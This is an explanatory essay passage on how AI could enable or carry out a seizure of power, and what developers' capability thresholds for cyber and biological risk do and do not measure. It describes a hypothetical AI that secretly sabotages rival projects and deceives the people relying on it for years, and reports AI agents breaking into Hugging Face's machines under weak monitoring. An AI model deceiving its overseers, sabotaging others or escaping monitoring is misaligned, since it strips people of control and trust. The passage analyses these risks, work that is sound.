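Those who seize power normally need the help of many others, who may refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. AIs that operated the weapons and ran the police would have no such reluctance unless someone had trained it into them. They would need to be only about as good as the soldiers and officials they replaced, not superhuman.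 Reliable obedience would help prevent AIs from rebelling, but it would also make it easier for people to use them to seize power.

One objection is that the plotters' opponents, including the government they were trying to overthrow, would have AI too. The plotters would need much better AI, or control over the AI that the army and police already used. A plot among people may also be easier to detect than an AI's private plan, because the plotters have to send messages and move money. Someone who directs every step can also supervise only a limited number of AIs at once.

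It is also debatable whether this would count as the disempowerment of humanity, since some people would remain in charge. Their rule could end, because dictators grow old, quarrel with their allies and lose wars, although a ruler whose guards were machines would be harder to remove. Still, nearly everyone else would lose about as much freedom as under a hostile AI. Extinction seems much less likely by this route, because most people who want to rule also want to live and need other people to rule over.

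It may not always be clear whether people are using an AI or the AI is using them. Sotala imagines a future in which Google follows an AI's strategic advice. The company becomes too powerful for society to stop, and the AI secretly sabotages other organisations' AI projects through code that is hard to understand. Google's managers officially make the decisions, but the AI is effectively in control. This would take far more ability than guarding a dictator's palace, because the AI would have to spend years deceiving the people who rely on it.

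### What developers' thresholds measure

AI companies set thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Like Sotala's crucial capabilities, these thresholds concern particular abilities rather than general intelligence.

OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity is called "Critical". Free Press Journal's *OpenAI’s Upcoming Astra AI Shows Major Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model could find previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from beginning to end, given only a general objective.

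Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it could significantly help a more expert group make novel weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 did.

| Threshold | Whose ability it measures | Position in late 2026 |
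|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity | The AI's own, without human help | OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra there |
| Anthropic's CB-1 | That of people with basic training, when the AI helps them | Anthropic has used stronger safeguards since 2025 because it could not rule out this kind of ability |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | That of expert groups, when the AI helps them | Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached it |

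OpenAI reached its judgement about Astra in stages. In early August, it said in a preliminary assessment that it could not rule out the Critical level, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* said that Astra "may meet" the threshold. The company named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*.

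Anthropic first applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, under an earlier version of its lower threshold. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the company said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it fell short of CB-2.

These are serious abilities, but none of the thresholds measures whether an AI could defeat humanity. An AI that can break into a well-defended network may be unable to stay there once people notice, and it would still depend on hardware and electricity that people supply. Even a very successful cyberattack falls far short of a global catastrophe. The most expensive on record, NotPetya in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage by the US government's estimate, which is a hundredth of the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's argument.

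Anthropic's levels measure how much a model would help people, not what an AI could do independently. Those people would still have to get the materials, do the laboratory work and release the weapon. An AI acting alone would have to hire or deceive somebody to do that work. But malicious people could use a model at CB-2 to help cause Sotala's ten million deaths, even if the model had no goals of its own.

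OpenAI and Anthropic have both strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out a dangerous ability. This is a sensible precaution, but it is weaker evidence of the ability than a demonstration. Companies also set their thresholds partly by judgement. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the thresholds.

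A model below a threshold can still be dangerous. OpenAI said that Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it had not rated any earlier model Critical. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's machines therefore ran on models that OpenAI had not rated Critical. Their numbers and weak monitoring helped them.

A test of a single model also can't detect gradual disempowerment, which depends on how many jobs and decisions people have handed over to AI. Kulveit and colleagues call for research on how to estimate it. Possible measures include workers' share of national income and the share of government revenue that comes from taxing them. Both could fall a long way before any model crossed a threshold for hacking or weapons.
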